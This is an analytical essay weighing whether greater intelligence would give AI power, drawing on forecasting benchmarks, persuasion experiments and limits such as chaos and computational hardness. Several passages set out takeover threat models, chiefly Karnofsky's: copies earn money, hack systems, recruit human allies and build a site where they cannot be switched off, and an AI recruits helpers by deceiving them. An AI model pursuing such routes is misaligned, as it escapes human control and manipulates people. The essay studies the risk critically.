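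Higher national income may also raise test scores, because richer countries have better schools, food and health care. National averages can change quickly. In Terviö's data, Finnish conscripts born in 1962 averaged 5.05 on the nine-point scale. By the mid-1990s the average had reached 5.87, and the military had to redefine the scale. Each point is half a standard deviation, so the average rose by the equivalent of about six IQ points in little more than a decade. Differences in institutions could also explain why some countries have both higher scores and higher incomes.

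Jones's figures therefore do not establish how much intelligence benefits a society. Patel's argument does not need them, because no individual, however clever, could build a space shuttle or a modern chip, and the experiments on cooperation do not use national IQ data. If the benefits of intelligence come mainly through groups, many moderately able AI systems working well together could matter more than one brilliant system.

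### Systems far outside the human range

In the forum discussion *Why should we assume that vastly increased intelligence results in vastly increased power?*, one participant suggests that people whose success others attribute to intelligence were mostly lucky, since millions of equally intelligent people achieved less. Another replies that humans are all at roughly the same level compared with a Gila monster, a kind of lizard, so it is no surprise that money and other resources determine who succeeds. But someone with Einstein's intellect who took up chess against five-year-olds might lose the first few games and would soon win consistently.

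Zagorsky's correlation of 0.30 between intelligence and income shows how this could work. If the relationship is linear, a person one standard deviation more intelligent than another will earn more only about 59% of the time, because everything else that affects income varies so much. If the same relationship held far beyond the human range, a system 20 standard deviations ahead would almost always earn more. The link would then be weak among people because they are so similar in intelligence, and its weakness would give no reassurance about a far more intelligent system.

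But the human data do not show that the line continues. The curve could flatten just beyond the human range or become steeper. The phrase "20 standard deviations" also has no clear meaning here, because IQ tests rank people against other people and nobody has scored that high.

Everyone in the Swedish records also had a body, a legal identity and the right to own property and stand for office, so the records show only how extra ability helps people who already have these. An AI system might have far more cognitive ability than any of them but far fewer ways to act on the world, which would put it outside the data in both respects. Human evidence can refute the claim that the cleverest person always ends up in charge, but it is not enough to predict how much power something much cleverer than people would have if it started without their rights.

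### Copies and numbers

The main reply to Patel accepts that power comes from cooperation and adds that an AI could cooperate with copies of itself. A reader who answered Patel on the Effective Altruism Forum argues that people need each other because their abilities differ. A physicist may understand what technology could do but not how to lead, while a politician with great authority may not know what technology makes possible. An AI could combine both kinds of understanding and run as thousands of nearly identical copies, so it would have a workforce without first having to win the trust of strangers.

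Karnofsky's argument, with its image of a hostile population connected to Earth only by the internet, needs no ability above the human level. It depends on the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Suppose that training the first human-level system takes $10^{30}$ calculations and that one copy needs $10^{14}$ calculations a second to think at human speed. The computing power used for training could then pay for

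$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16} \text{ seconds}$$

of thinking, or about 320 million years. Spread over one year, that is 320 million copies, nearly as many as there are people in the United States. Karnofsky likewise estimated several hundred million. The number depends heavily on the assumptions: if each copy needed ten times as much computing power, there would be 32 million.

Karnofsky thinks that such a population could earn money, break into computer systems and recruit human allies. The allies could help it set up a site with its own computers, where its opponents could not easily switch it off. A human could have thought of a plan to do all of this.

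However, the copies would have to run on computers that someone owns. A company that runs 300 million copies can see its electricity bill and can normally stop them. Until the copies have their own site, the AI therefore has the power of their numbers only with the owner's permission. That changes only if the copies can take over computers without the owner noticing, or if turning them off would do the owner too much harm.

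Copies also need not cooperate with each other. Identical copies have a reason to work together if they want the same future for the world, but they are rivals if each wants only its own success. If a thousand competing firms use a system that faithfully serves its user, its copies will work for a thousand competing aims, which is close to Patel's picture of the future economy. Identical copies may also share blind spots, so they could all make the same error, whereas a human organisation of that size would contain people who saw the problem differently.

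Finally, copies of an AI system can provide labour, but they can't replace the recognition that gives a president's orders force, which comes from human soldiers and officials. They could make that recognition less necessary, though. Rulers need the loyalty of soldiers and workers because people can refuse to fight or work. If machines did most of the fighting and producing, whoever controlled them would need the consent of far fewer people. The argument from numbers therefore becomes much stronger once AI systems can do physical work as well as think.

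Whether this supports the link between intelligence and power depends on what one counts as the intelligent agent. Karnofsky keeps each copy's ability at the human level and increases only the number of copies, so any gain in power comes from numbers and coordination. If one counts each copy as the agent, his argument fits Patel's account of where power comes from rather than the claim that greater cognitive ability brings power. Ability still matters as a threshold, because a million copies of a system that cannot do a job are no better than one. It may also help pay for more copies.

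Bostrom would count a large enough population of cooperating minds as a "collective superintelligence". If the population is a single agent, its cognitive ability exceeds any human's, and a version of the older claim that superior intelligence brings power applies to it. But by the same reasoning, a large company or a country is also a superhuman intelligence, and such groups have competed for centuries without any of them gaining control of everything.

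The two versions of the argument suggest different warning signs. An AI system that reasons far better than any person may be the best warning if the danger is individual brilliance, but if the danger is the number of AI systems, a government would learn more from watching who owns the chips, how many copies are running and whether those copies all work for the same person or organization.

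## Whether AI can go far beyond people at forecasting and persuasion

An AI that sought power would have to predict what people will do and get them to do what it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, especially teams using simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think most of the remaining error is irreducible because the outcomes are partly random. They did not say how large a lead would count as meaningful.

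The AI Futures Project agrees that some error is irreducible but sees no reason why the limit should lie at the human level. It also denies that there is a single human level, since the best forecaster in a city of a million will probably beat the best in a village of 100, and better methods raise the standard further. In 1980, someone might have thought professional pundits marked the limit of human forecasting. By 2010 the obvious choice was "superforecasters", the unusually accurate people whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock had identified, and by 2020 it was teams of superforecasters. The group argues similarly that someone who had met only the people of one village could not have foreseen a persuader as skilled as Ronald Reagan.

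This history is a good reason to doubt claims that the current record is the last. It doesn't show how much room for improvement is left, because records also keep falling in smaller and smaller steps as they approach a limit. The AI Futures Project concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well and that there may not be much room left to improve at forecasting.

### Scoring a forecast

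Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a forecaster gives a candidate a 70% chance of winning an election and the candidate wins, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the candidate loses, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

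Now suppose that the candidate's real chance is 70%. A forecaster who says exactly that can expect an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and one who says 90% can expect 0.25. In general, if the real chance is $p$ and the forecast is $q$, the expected score is

$$p(1-p) + (q-p)^2$$

The first term is the irreducible error, and the second is the forecaster's own error. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that the second term is already small for trained teams.

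However, the first term depends on what information a forecaster can get. Suppose a private poll would reveal whether the candidate's chance is really 95% or 45%, with each equally likely. Without the poll, the best possible forecast is 70%, with an expected score of 0.21. With the poll, the expected score improves to about 0.15. An AI that collects more information than people can therefore beat the best human forecast even if the humans have made no mistake. Uncertainty is irreducible for everyone only when no obtainable information would reduce it, as with the weather on a polling day a year away, which is unpredictable because weather is chaotic.

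### ForecastBench

The best-known comparison of AI systems with superforecasters is ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, of which Tetlock is president. Each round has 500 questions about future events, so, as Epoch AI points out, no model can have learned the answers in training. Half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from sources such as stock prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms and often concern one-off events.

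The benchmark adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty and converts them into an index equal to 100 × (1 − √Brier). A perfect forecaster gets 100 and one who always says 50% gets 50. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives 68.9 for the typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and a little over 61 for language models without special tuning. A forecaster who gave every event on a list a 68.9% chance would also score 68.9 if they all happened. Even superforecasters are therefore closer to the score for always saying 50% than to a perfect score, but the index can't show how much of the remaining gap anyone could close.

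In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system ranked highest, followed by systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, gathers forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, where no AI had led before. The result came earlier than most people had expected. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* discusses a survey published in February, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark's human score by 2028 and the median expert by 2030.

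"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. None of these is small enough to establish a difference, but a real difference could still exist. The institute says that the margins of error overlap substantially and that the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

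The human forecasts in the comparison are also old. Dominus's *The Copier Line* (2026) describes how 39 superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024, and the AI systems have since answered different questions. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compensate, but admits that it becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although randomised experiments have found that teams do better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the outcome, but this objection bears directly on Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which was about teams. Its complaint about the questions is also directly relevant to that prediction, since one market question was whether Lionel Messi would outscore Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, which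 has little to do with geopolitics.

Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the markets. For market questions, forecasters are given the source market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Dominus found that ForecastBench's own test models scored 51.5 on market questions without the price, barely better than forecasting 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. They would have scored about 70.9 by submitting the price unchanged. Of 527 forecasters with enough results to analyse, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were given, and none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests.

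This counts against most of the AI systems, but it does not distinguish the best AI from the best people, because the superforecasters also saw the price. One of them wrote that the current market price of 36% seemed about right. The superforecasters and Cassi came closest to a proven improvement on the price, scoring about 4.7 and 5.7 index points above it, respectively.

A real lead would also be hard to detect on this benchmark. By August, only 57 of the superforecasters' market questions had an answer. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.017 better than that of the market price on the day the forecasts were due, with a margin of error of about 0.017 either way. Cassi's was better by 0.022, with a similar margin. The difference between them, 0.005, is much smaller than the uncertainty about either. Because margins of error shrink with the square root of the number of questions, measuring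 the superforecasters to within 0.005 would take about 650 answered questions. Half of all the market questions also had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves even an ideal forecaster little room to improve on the market.

Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times test of an AI system on past interest-rate decisions by the US Federal Reserve. The AI did no better than the market, and its explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Before the September 2025 cut, they put its probability at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI was at first below 90%. But a few such decisions cannot establish who forecasts better. On the Brier scale, where lower is better, a 90% forecast of an event that happens scores 0.01, only slightly worse than the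 0 for a 100% forecast, while a 100% forecast of an event that doesn't happen scores 1.

The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Scott Alexander still relied on the July result when he surveyed the field in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) on 19 November.

### The Metaculus contests

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a more direct test. It compares a team of ten of its best forecasters, whom it calls Pros, with a team of the ten best bots. Both teams answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. The spring 2026 round had 99 shared questions. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it among themselves, so they resemble the trained team that Narayanan and Kapoor described much more closely than the ForecastBench superforecasters do.

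The score for a yes-or-no question compares the probabilities that the bots and the Pros gave to the actual outcome. It is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the Pros' probability. A score of zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the scores so far.

| Round | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Was the Pros' lead statistically significant? |
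|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | no |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | no |

A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did (60% instead of 73%, for example). A score of −0.26 means a difference of about a quarter of one per cent, for which Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935. The bots caught up within about a year, but four of the ten Pros still individually ranked above every bot in the summer.

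A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the team of ten, because the added bots were weaker forecasters. This is slight evidence against the view that having many AI systems is enough to make AI powerful.

The Metaculus Cup is an open forecasting contest with about fifty questions. In spring 2026, humans took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. On 20 August, a bot led the summer contest and bots held five of the top ten places (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). With so few questions, luck strongly affects who wins.

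De Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close and attributes this mainly to speed. A model can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. He still considers AI's judgement generally worse than people's, but he now thinks judgement matters less in forecasting than he had believed, because people often use it in place of analysis they don't have time to do. If he is right, much of the improvement comes from collecting information that human forecasters could have found but didn't.

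### Forecasting for money

Alexander's July 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay, *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes what happens when people use such systems. The founder of one forecasting company told him that its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander asked whether the AI could multiply its money by the same factor again, which would have produced more than $100 billion. The founder said no, because Kalshi had a limited amount of easy money, the AI had already taken it, and rivals with similar systems had begun competing for what was left.

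Alexander thinks the AI profited mainly by being fast and diligent, and the profit does not show that it predicted events better than the best people could. A skilled human may need many hours to find a mispriced bet, and can then stake only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can look for such mistakes in hundreds of markets every week. The stories told at conferences are also a biased sample, because they come from the people whose systems won.

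The case is more informative about the returns to intelligence. A trader on a prediction market wins money that other traders lose, so even a trader who became twice as skilled could not win more than the others were willing to stake on mistaken beliefs. The AI's gain was enormous relative to $35, then levelled off at a limit set by the market. Stock markets are far larger, and another founder told Alexander that their company's AI was beating them by 25%. But other traders would respond there too, and if a fund kept winning, its own large trades would move prices against it.

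### Matching people and surpassing them

Both sides of the argument can accept that AI would one day forecast as well as the best people. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that it would not do meaningfully better, so parity is consistent with their prediction. Parity does rule out one way they could have been right by a wide margin, which is that geopolitical forecasting demands a kind of judgement AI lacks. A clear and lasting lead over teams like the Metaculus Pros would refute their prediction. If AI plateaued at the level of the best teams while it went on improving at everything else, that would be good evidence for their prediction, and Alexander says he would then take their doubts about superhuman persuasion and research more seriously. In July he expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

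The record of forecasts about AI progress suggests that the best people are not at the limit of forecasting accuracy. Alexander writes in November that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, during 2026, and it did. That surprise alone proves little, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But when errors go in the same direction year after year, a forecaster could correct them by expecting faster progress, so they can't be irreducible. AI may be a special case, however, and these errors don't show that forecasts of elections or wars are similarly biased.

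Parity on ordinary questions is also limited evidence about planning, because a planner needs conditional forecasts, which estimate what would happen if somebody took a certain action. About a year before Alexander's November essay, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander consulted thought that AI still trailed the top superforecasters on conditional questions. Causal questions are harder still. A governing party may lose an election because the economy is bad, and the economy may then stay bad even though the change of government did no harm. Researchers can't rerun an election to check, so the institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv*, where they can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows.

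AI forecasters will matter even if they are no better than people, because they are cheap. One system answered Alexander's question about the future of the common cold in five minutes for $8, after consulting 212 sources. He estimates that a team of human superforecasters would have taken weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. Anyone with a few dollars can now get roughly what only a few institutions could afford before. This wider access gives no one forecaster an advantage over everyone else, and in this respect it resembles the spread of a normal technology.

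### Changing people's opinions

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted in 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence (Tadepalli, 2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*). At first, research did not support his prediction. A 2025 analysis that pooled seven earlier studies found AI about as persuasive as people on average, though results varied widely with the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message.

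Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, several of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, then compared AI with much stronger human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included ordinary people, the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. According to Tadepalli's summary, the AI systems moved people's views on policy about five points further than the elite debaters and canvassers did. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations for Save the Children.

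The researchers also gave the human experts a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at important moments. The AI kept its advantage. The experts tied with it only after coaching, and only when the researchers made it reply at human speed and in messages of human length. The AI probably won by presenting more information in the same time, much as AI forecasters gain from reading more, without needing a deeper understanding of the person it was talking to.

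The tie explains the AI's lead but doesn't reduce it, because an AI in actual use would not slow itself down, and answering every objection immediately with relevant facts is part of what makes a persuader effective. A defender of the normal technology view could still take the tie as a sign that people are already near the limit of how persuasive a sentence can be. The lead also depends on written conversation, where fast typing and a vast memory help most, and it may not carry over to a dinner or a public meeting.

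Some of AI's influence may also come from how people treat it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person and others believed they were talking to an AI. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people thought of an AI's opinion as fixed and saw little point in disputing it. Because both groups talked to the same model, its ability doesn't explain the difference between them. An AI that posed as a human to recruit helpers would lose this benefit.

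### Getting people to act against their interests

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests, not about changing their opinions. Adopting a new view on a policy usually doesn't harm the person who adopts it. Donating to charity costs money, so the fundraising result is a closer test of the prediction, but many donors want to help children and are glad afterwards that they gave. Persuading someone to support a cause they care about is easier than persuading them to give all their savings to a stranger or commit a crime that could send them to prison.

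An AI that is good at changing opinions is not necessarily good at changing actions, because the two respond differently. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that a conversation with an AI made participants 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. The researchers tested five models with three types of conversation each, and in a second study they tested eight persuasion strategies. The versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. People's attitudes changed more when they felt they had learned something, but that feeling had no such link with signing. Presenting many facts, which wins debates, may therefore be the wrong way to get people to act.

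*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested whether a chatbot could steer shoppers towards sponsored products. This is nearer to the disputed case, because a seller's interest can differ from a buyer's. When the chatbot only displayed sponsored products first, 26.8% of shoppers chose one, about the same as with an ordinary search page. When it actively promoted them, 55.5% chose one, even though the products were labelled "Sponsored" and the shoppers knew that the chatbot would promote some items. With a version that tried to hide its intentions, 40.7% chose one.

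Participants could then keep their product or take cash instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the product, depending on the version, and the differences were not statistically significant. The chatbot strongly influenced which product people picked but did not make them noticeably more willing to give up money for it. People lose little by choosing one product over a similar one, so the result fits the idea that influence weakens when they have more to lose. The study compared the chatbot with a search page, so it does not test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, which would require a comparison with a good salesperson.

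Outside experiments, a persuader needs people who are willing to listen. Tadepalli cites a study in which AI talked with voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and had several times the effect of typical political advertisements. But advertisements also reach people who never asked for them. According to Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI. If those conversations had moved each of the 73 by ten points on a 100-point scale, the average opinion of all 8,000 would have shifted by less than a tenth of a point. Huxiu adds that most experiments record what people say immediately afterwards, and that someone who finds an argument convincing at the time may reconsider later.

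Tadepalli concludes that AI's persuasive power has not carried over from experiments to the world. If it had, he argues, some results should be visible, since every political campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), a report from the research organisation Forethought, takes a similar but more cautious view. Linch also defines persuasion much more broadly, to include deception, building relationships and creating new ideologies, and thinks that researchers understand AI's persuasive abilities far less well than its mathematical ones. A campaign that won votes by such means would have good reason to hide it, so the lack of visible cases is weaker evidence than Tadepalli suggests.

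More people may also become willing to talk to an AI. Huxiu notes that if one assistant became the usual way to search, shop and follow the news, even a small effect in each conversation would give its owner great influence. That influence would come from people getting their information through the assistant, so an equally skilled rival with no users would not have it.

Recruiting a helper for a takeover would be harder than anything in these experiments. The AI would have to keep the helper's loyalty for months, while friends, colleagues and perhaps other AI systems argued against it and the police threatened punishment. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. People who are deceived about what they are doing, or whom they are working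 for, can help without agreeing to act against their interests. An AI might therefore still recruit helpers by deceiving them, even if Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is correct.

No large experiment has yet compared AI with trained people at the task they named. Researchers can't ethically talk volunteers into ruinous decisions, so they will have to work with small sums of money or study real fraud. If AI swindlers took much more from each person they approached than the most skilled human swindlers do, that would be strong evidence against the prediction, but earning more only by approaching more people would not be.

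## Limits that more thinking may not remove

Some forecasting errors arise because the world is partly unpredictable, and any forecaster would make them. Any agent would also face calculations too long for any computer, facts that nobody has observed, and experiments that take a fixed amount of time. If such obstacles are common, each gain in intelligence adds less power than the last, and a superintelligence might be only somewhat more powerful than a clever person in the same position. Those who believe superintelligence implies power usually reply that a clever enough agent would find a way around these obstacles.

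### Chaos

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. The weather is the standard example. No instrument measures the atmosphere perfectly, so every forecast starts with a small error, which keeps doubling until the forecast is no better than the average for the season. Suppose that the error starts at size $e$, doubles every $T$ days and makes the forecast useless when it reaches size $E$. The forecast is then useful for this many days:

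$$T \log_2\frac{E}{e}$$

Measuring 1,000 times more precisely divides $e$ by 1,000 and extends the forecast by $T \log_2 1000$, or about $10T$ days. If the error doubles every two days, that is about 20 more days. Measuring a million times more precisely extends it by only about 40 days. Similarly, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Machines of Loving Grace* that even an enormous increase in computing power lets a forecaster see only slightly further ahead. A better reasoner can't recover information that the instruments never recorded. It can still predict averages, for example that London will be colder next January than next July.

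The usual reply is that an agent can steer or simplify what it cannot predict. A pinball expert cannot predict where the ball will be after ten bounces, but can catch it on a flipper and start again from a known position. A farmer with a greenhouse doesn't need to know when the next hailstorm will come. According to a paraphrase quoted in Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the mathematician John von Neumann proposed in a lecture around 1950 to predict the weather's stable processes and control its unstable ones, but people still cannot control the weather.

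Steering takes more than intelligence. The pinball player has flippers, watches the ball constantly and keeps correcting its path. An agent that steers a market or a government likewise needs current information and some means of intervening, so the reply works best for agents that already have many ways to act. It works less well against opponents who are also steering. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who picks each move by rolling a die will lose a third of the games on average, whether the opponent is a child or a superintelligence.

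### Strategy in an unpredictable world

The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, apply similar reasoning to strategy. They expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and at least parts of science, but doubt it will have the same advantage in plans that take years and depend on what many people do. The best weather models beat simple ones by a wide margin a few days ahead, but that margin disappears as the forecast gets longer. They think the advantage of superior cognition in business and politics shrinks similarly as plans get longer.

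Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and AI runs the other entirely. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human can follow the reasoning and check whether market share rises. The AI chief executive might pursue a strategy that nobody can explain briefly, like a queen sacrifice in chess whose only justification is a huge tree of moves and countermoves. Barak and Edelman see little evidence that such strategies work in the real world, where unforeseen events keep upsetting them. They conclude that an AI with long-term goals would have no overwhelming advantage over people who use AI systems with short-term goals. An AI trying to take control would have to defeat people with those systems, not people as they are today.

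Long plans are fragile, as Barak and Edelman say. If a plan needs 20 separate predictions to come true, and each has a 90% chance, the plan works about 12% of the time. But a planner who could raise each chance to 95% would succeed about 36% of the time, three times as often. Small advantages matter more in a long plan, unless chance limits every planner to the same 90%. The argument therefore depends on people being close to the limit of what anyone could predict about each step, and it is unclear how often they are.

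Barak and Edelman also cite the Swedish test scores, in which chief executives and politicians score lower on average than doctors and economists. They argue that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% of scores. But leaders' average scores don't show how much more they would achieve with greater ability.

A further argument is that long tasks are hard to learn through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives rewards for good results. If each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, a system that acts at random completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time but a 1,000-step task only about once in 23,000 attempts, so it would hardly ever receive the reward it needs to learn from. A chess program can also return to an earlier position and try another move, which a company can't do after a failed merger.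 Developers can reduce this difficulty by rewarding progress along the way or by starting with a system that already knows a great deal. When Barak and Edelman wrote, reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games, but that has since changed.

One reader objected that an AI needs to find only one long-range plan with a large advantage, whereas Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such plan. Another pointed out that scientists also work towards distant goals. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes, long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. But competitors, voters and prices change while people work towards a goal, unlike the facts of mathematics.

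A strategist can also benefit from greater ability by noticing opportunities early and revising plans quickly, even if nobody can see five years ahead. Humans with AI advisers could do this too, as long as they understood the advice and acted on it in time.

### Problems that take too much computation

Computational complexity theory studies how fast the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. If the best method for a problem with $n$ parts takes $2^n$ steps, a computer that is 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more parts in the same time, because $2^{10}$ is 1,024. If the method takes $n^2$ steps, the faster computer can handle about 32 times as many parts. Some critics of the superintelligence view infer that even vast increases in thinking power will bring modest results. Keith Adams (2026) argues in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* that this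 theory is a sturdier basis for judging what AI can do than intuitions about intelligence.

The writer Ramez Naam used an argument of this kind against recursive self-improvement. Suppose that designing a mind takes work proportional to the square of its intelligence. If a team with an intelligence of 1 can design an AI with an intelligence of 1, then an AI with an intelligence of 2 can do twice the work, which is enough to design one with an intelligence of √2, or about 1.4. The new AI would have only 70% of its designer's ability. Gwern objects that the designer could instead copy itself, producing a second AI of equal ability with almost no effort. It could also use more computers or take more time. Diminishing returns slow self-improvement, but Naam's calculation does not show that it would stop near the human level.

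Gwern breaks the wider argument into four steps and thinks each one is doubtful or false. The steps are that most important tasks are computationally hard, that on hard tasks the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals, that solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards, and that these small differences stay small over time.

Many hardness results apply only to methods that must find a perfect answer in every possible case. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Computers have found the exact answer for as many as 85,900 cities. By 2007, researchers had also found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474% longer than the best possible one. *10 quick takes about AGI* likewise argues that complexity theory sets no practical limit on AI, because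 its results mainly concern methods that must solve every instance of a problem. That goes too far as a rule of thumb. A reader replying to Gwern in *Complexity no bar to AI* points out that sorting a list is easy in practice and simulating quantum mechanics is hard, as the theory suggests.

An agent may also be able to change the problem. Warehouse robots don't need to see as well as people if they can follow lines painted on the floor. Codebreaking is a stronger example, because cryptographers choose problems that are hard to solve. According to Gwern, the documents Edward Snowden leaked show that the US National Security Agency often avoided solving these problems by intercepting computers in the post and planting devices in them, tapping cables, stealing keys and obtaining others by legal order. But these methods required money, staff, submarines and legal powers. An AI with none of these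 might have to break the encryption mathematically.

Small differences in skill can also have large effects. Gwern compares Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating of about 2882 with a 2016 program's rating of 3358. By the standard formula, the program should score about 94% against Carlsen. If there were no draws, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches. A firm that made slightly better decisions every day could gain a similar advantage, although its rivals could copy what worked. Hard problems limit people and machines alike, so their difficulty is little guide to the gap between the two. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, adds that robots trying to defeat humanity would need only better rules of thumb than people have, not perfect solutions to hard problems.

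### Data and experiment

The technology writer Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. In The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he argues that reading everything scientists have published and thinking about it would not be enough to work out how the human body ages, because the answer depends on observations nobody has made. Physicists 1,000 times smarter would still need a particle collider to learn what happens in collisions at untested energies. Kelly expects AI to speed up science considerably, but he considers intelligence only one factor in progress, alongside experiments, prototypes and failures.

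Simulations can replace some experiments. Kelly replies that a simulation runs faster than the real thing only because it leaves something out, and that researchers must check against reality that the missing details don't matter. The warning is fair, but leaving details out is often harmless. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead while treating the Moon as a simple ball. Leaving details out is riskiest in subjects such as biology, where a small molecular detail can determine whether a drug works.

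Better reasoners also need fewer experiments. Suppose one of 1,000 samples is contaminated and each test takes a week. Testing the samples one at a time would take about 500 weeks on average. A cleverer researcher could test a mixture of half the samples, then do the same with the half that must contain the contaminant, and find the contaminated sample in ten weeks. A still cleverer one could find it in one week by numbering the samples in binary and testing ten mixtures at once, one for each digit. Each mixture would contain the samples with a 1 in that position, so the contaminated sample's number would have a 1 wherever a mixture tested positive and a 0 everywhere else.

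Good design has cut the wait from nearly ten years to one week, but more thought can't shorten it further without a faster test. No plan can guarantee an answer with fewer than ten yes-or-no tests, because nine tests have only 512 possible combinations of results. The example is unusually favourable, since the researcher knows from the start that exactly one sample is contaminated. In much of science, the result of one experiment determines which question to ask next, so researchers can't run all their tests at once.

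Some supporters of the superintelligence view argue that experiments are mainly a substitute for calculation, since the known laws of physics can be written in a few lines. But the laws alone don't determine what exists. Without information about the history of life on Earth, nobody could deduce from them that dogs exist. A superintelligence might learn much more from existing data than people have, but nobody knows how much more. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, supports both sides. It solved a problem that decades of physical modelling had not, but it learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent those decades measuring.

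### Marginal returns to intelligence

In his essay, Amodei tries to assess how far intelligence would go against such limits. He describes a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, works at 10 to 100 times human speed and runs as millions of copies, and he compares it to a country of geniuses in a data centre. He then discusses the "marginal returns to intelligence", by analogy with the returns to labour or capital. An air force with no spare planes gains little by hiring another pilot, and Amodei thinks people should ask in the same way how much being smarter would help with a given task, and over what period. He suggests five factors that could limit the returns to intelligence.

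| Factor | Example | What intelligence might do about it over time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | cells and animals grow at their own pace | find ways to learn from cell cultures what now requires live animals |
| Need for data | physicists have many theories and few results to choose between them | build a bigger particle accelerator |
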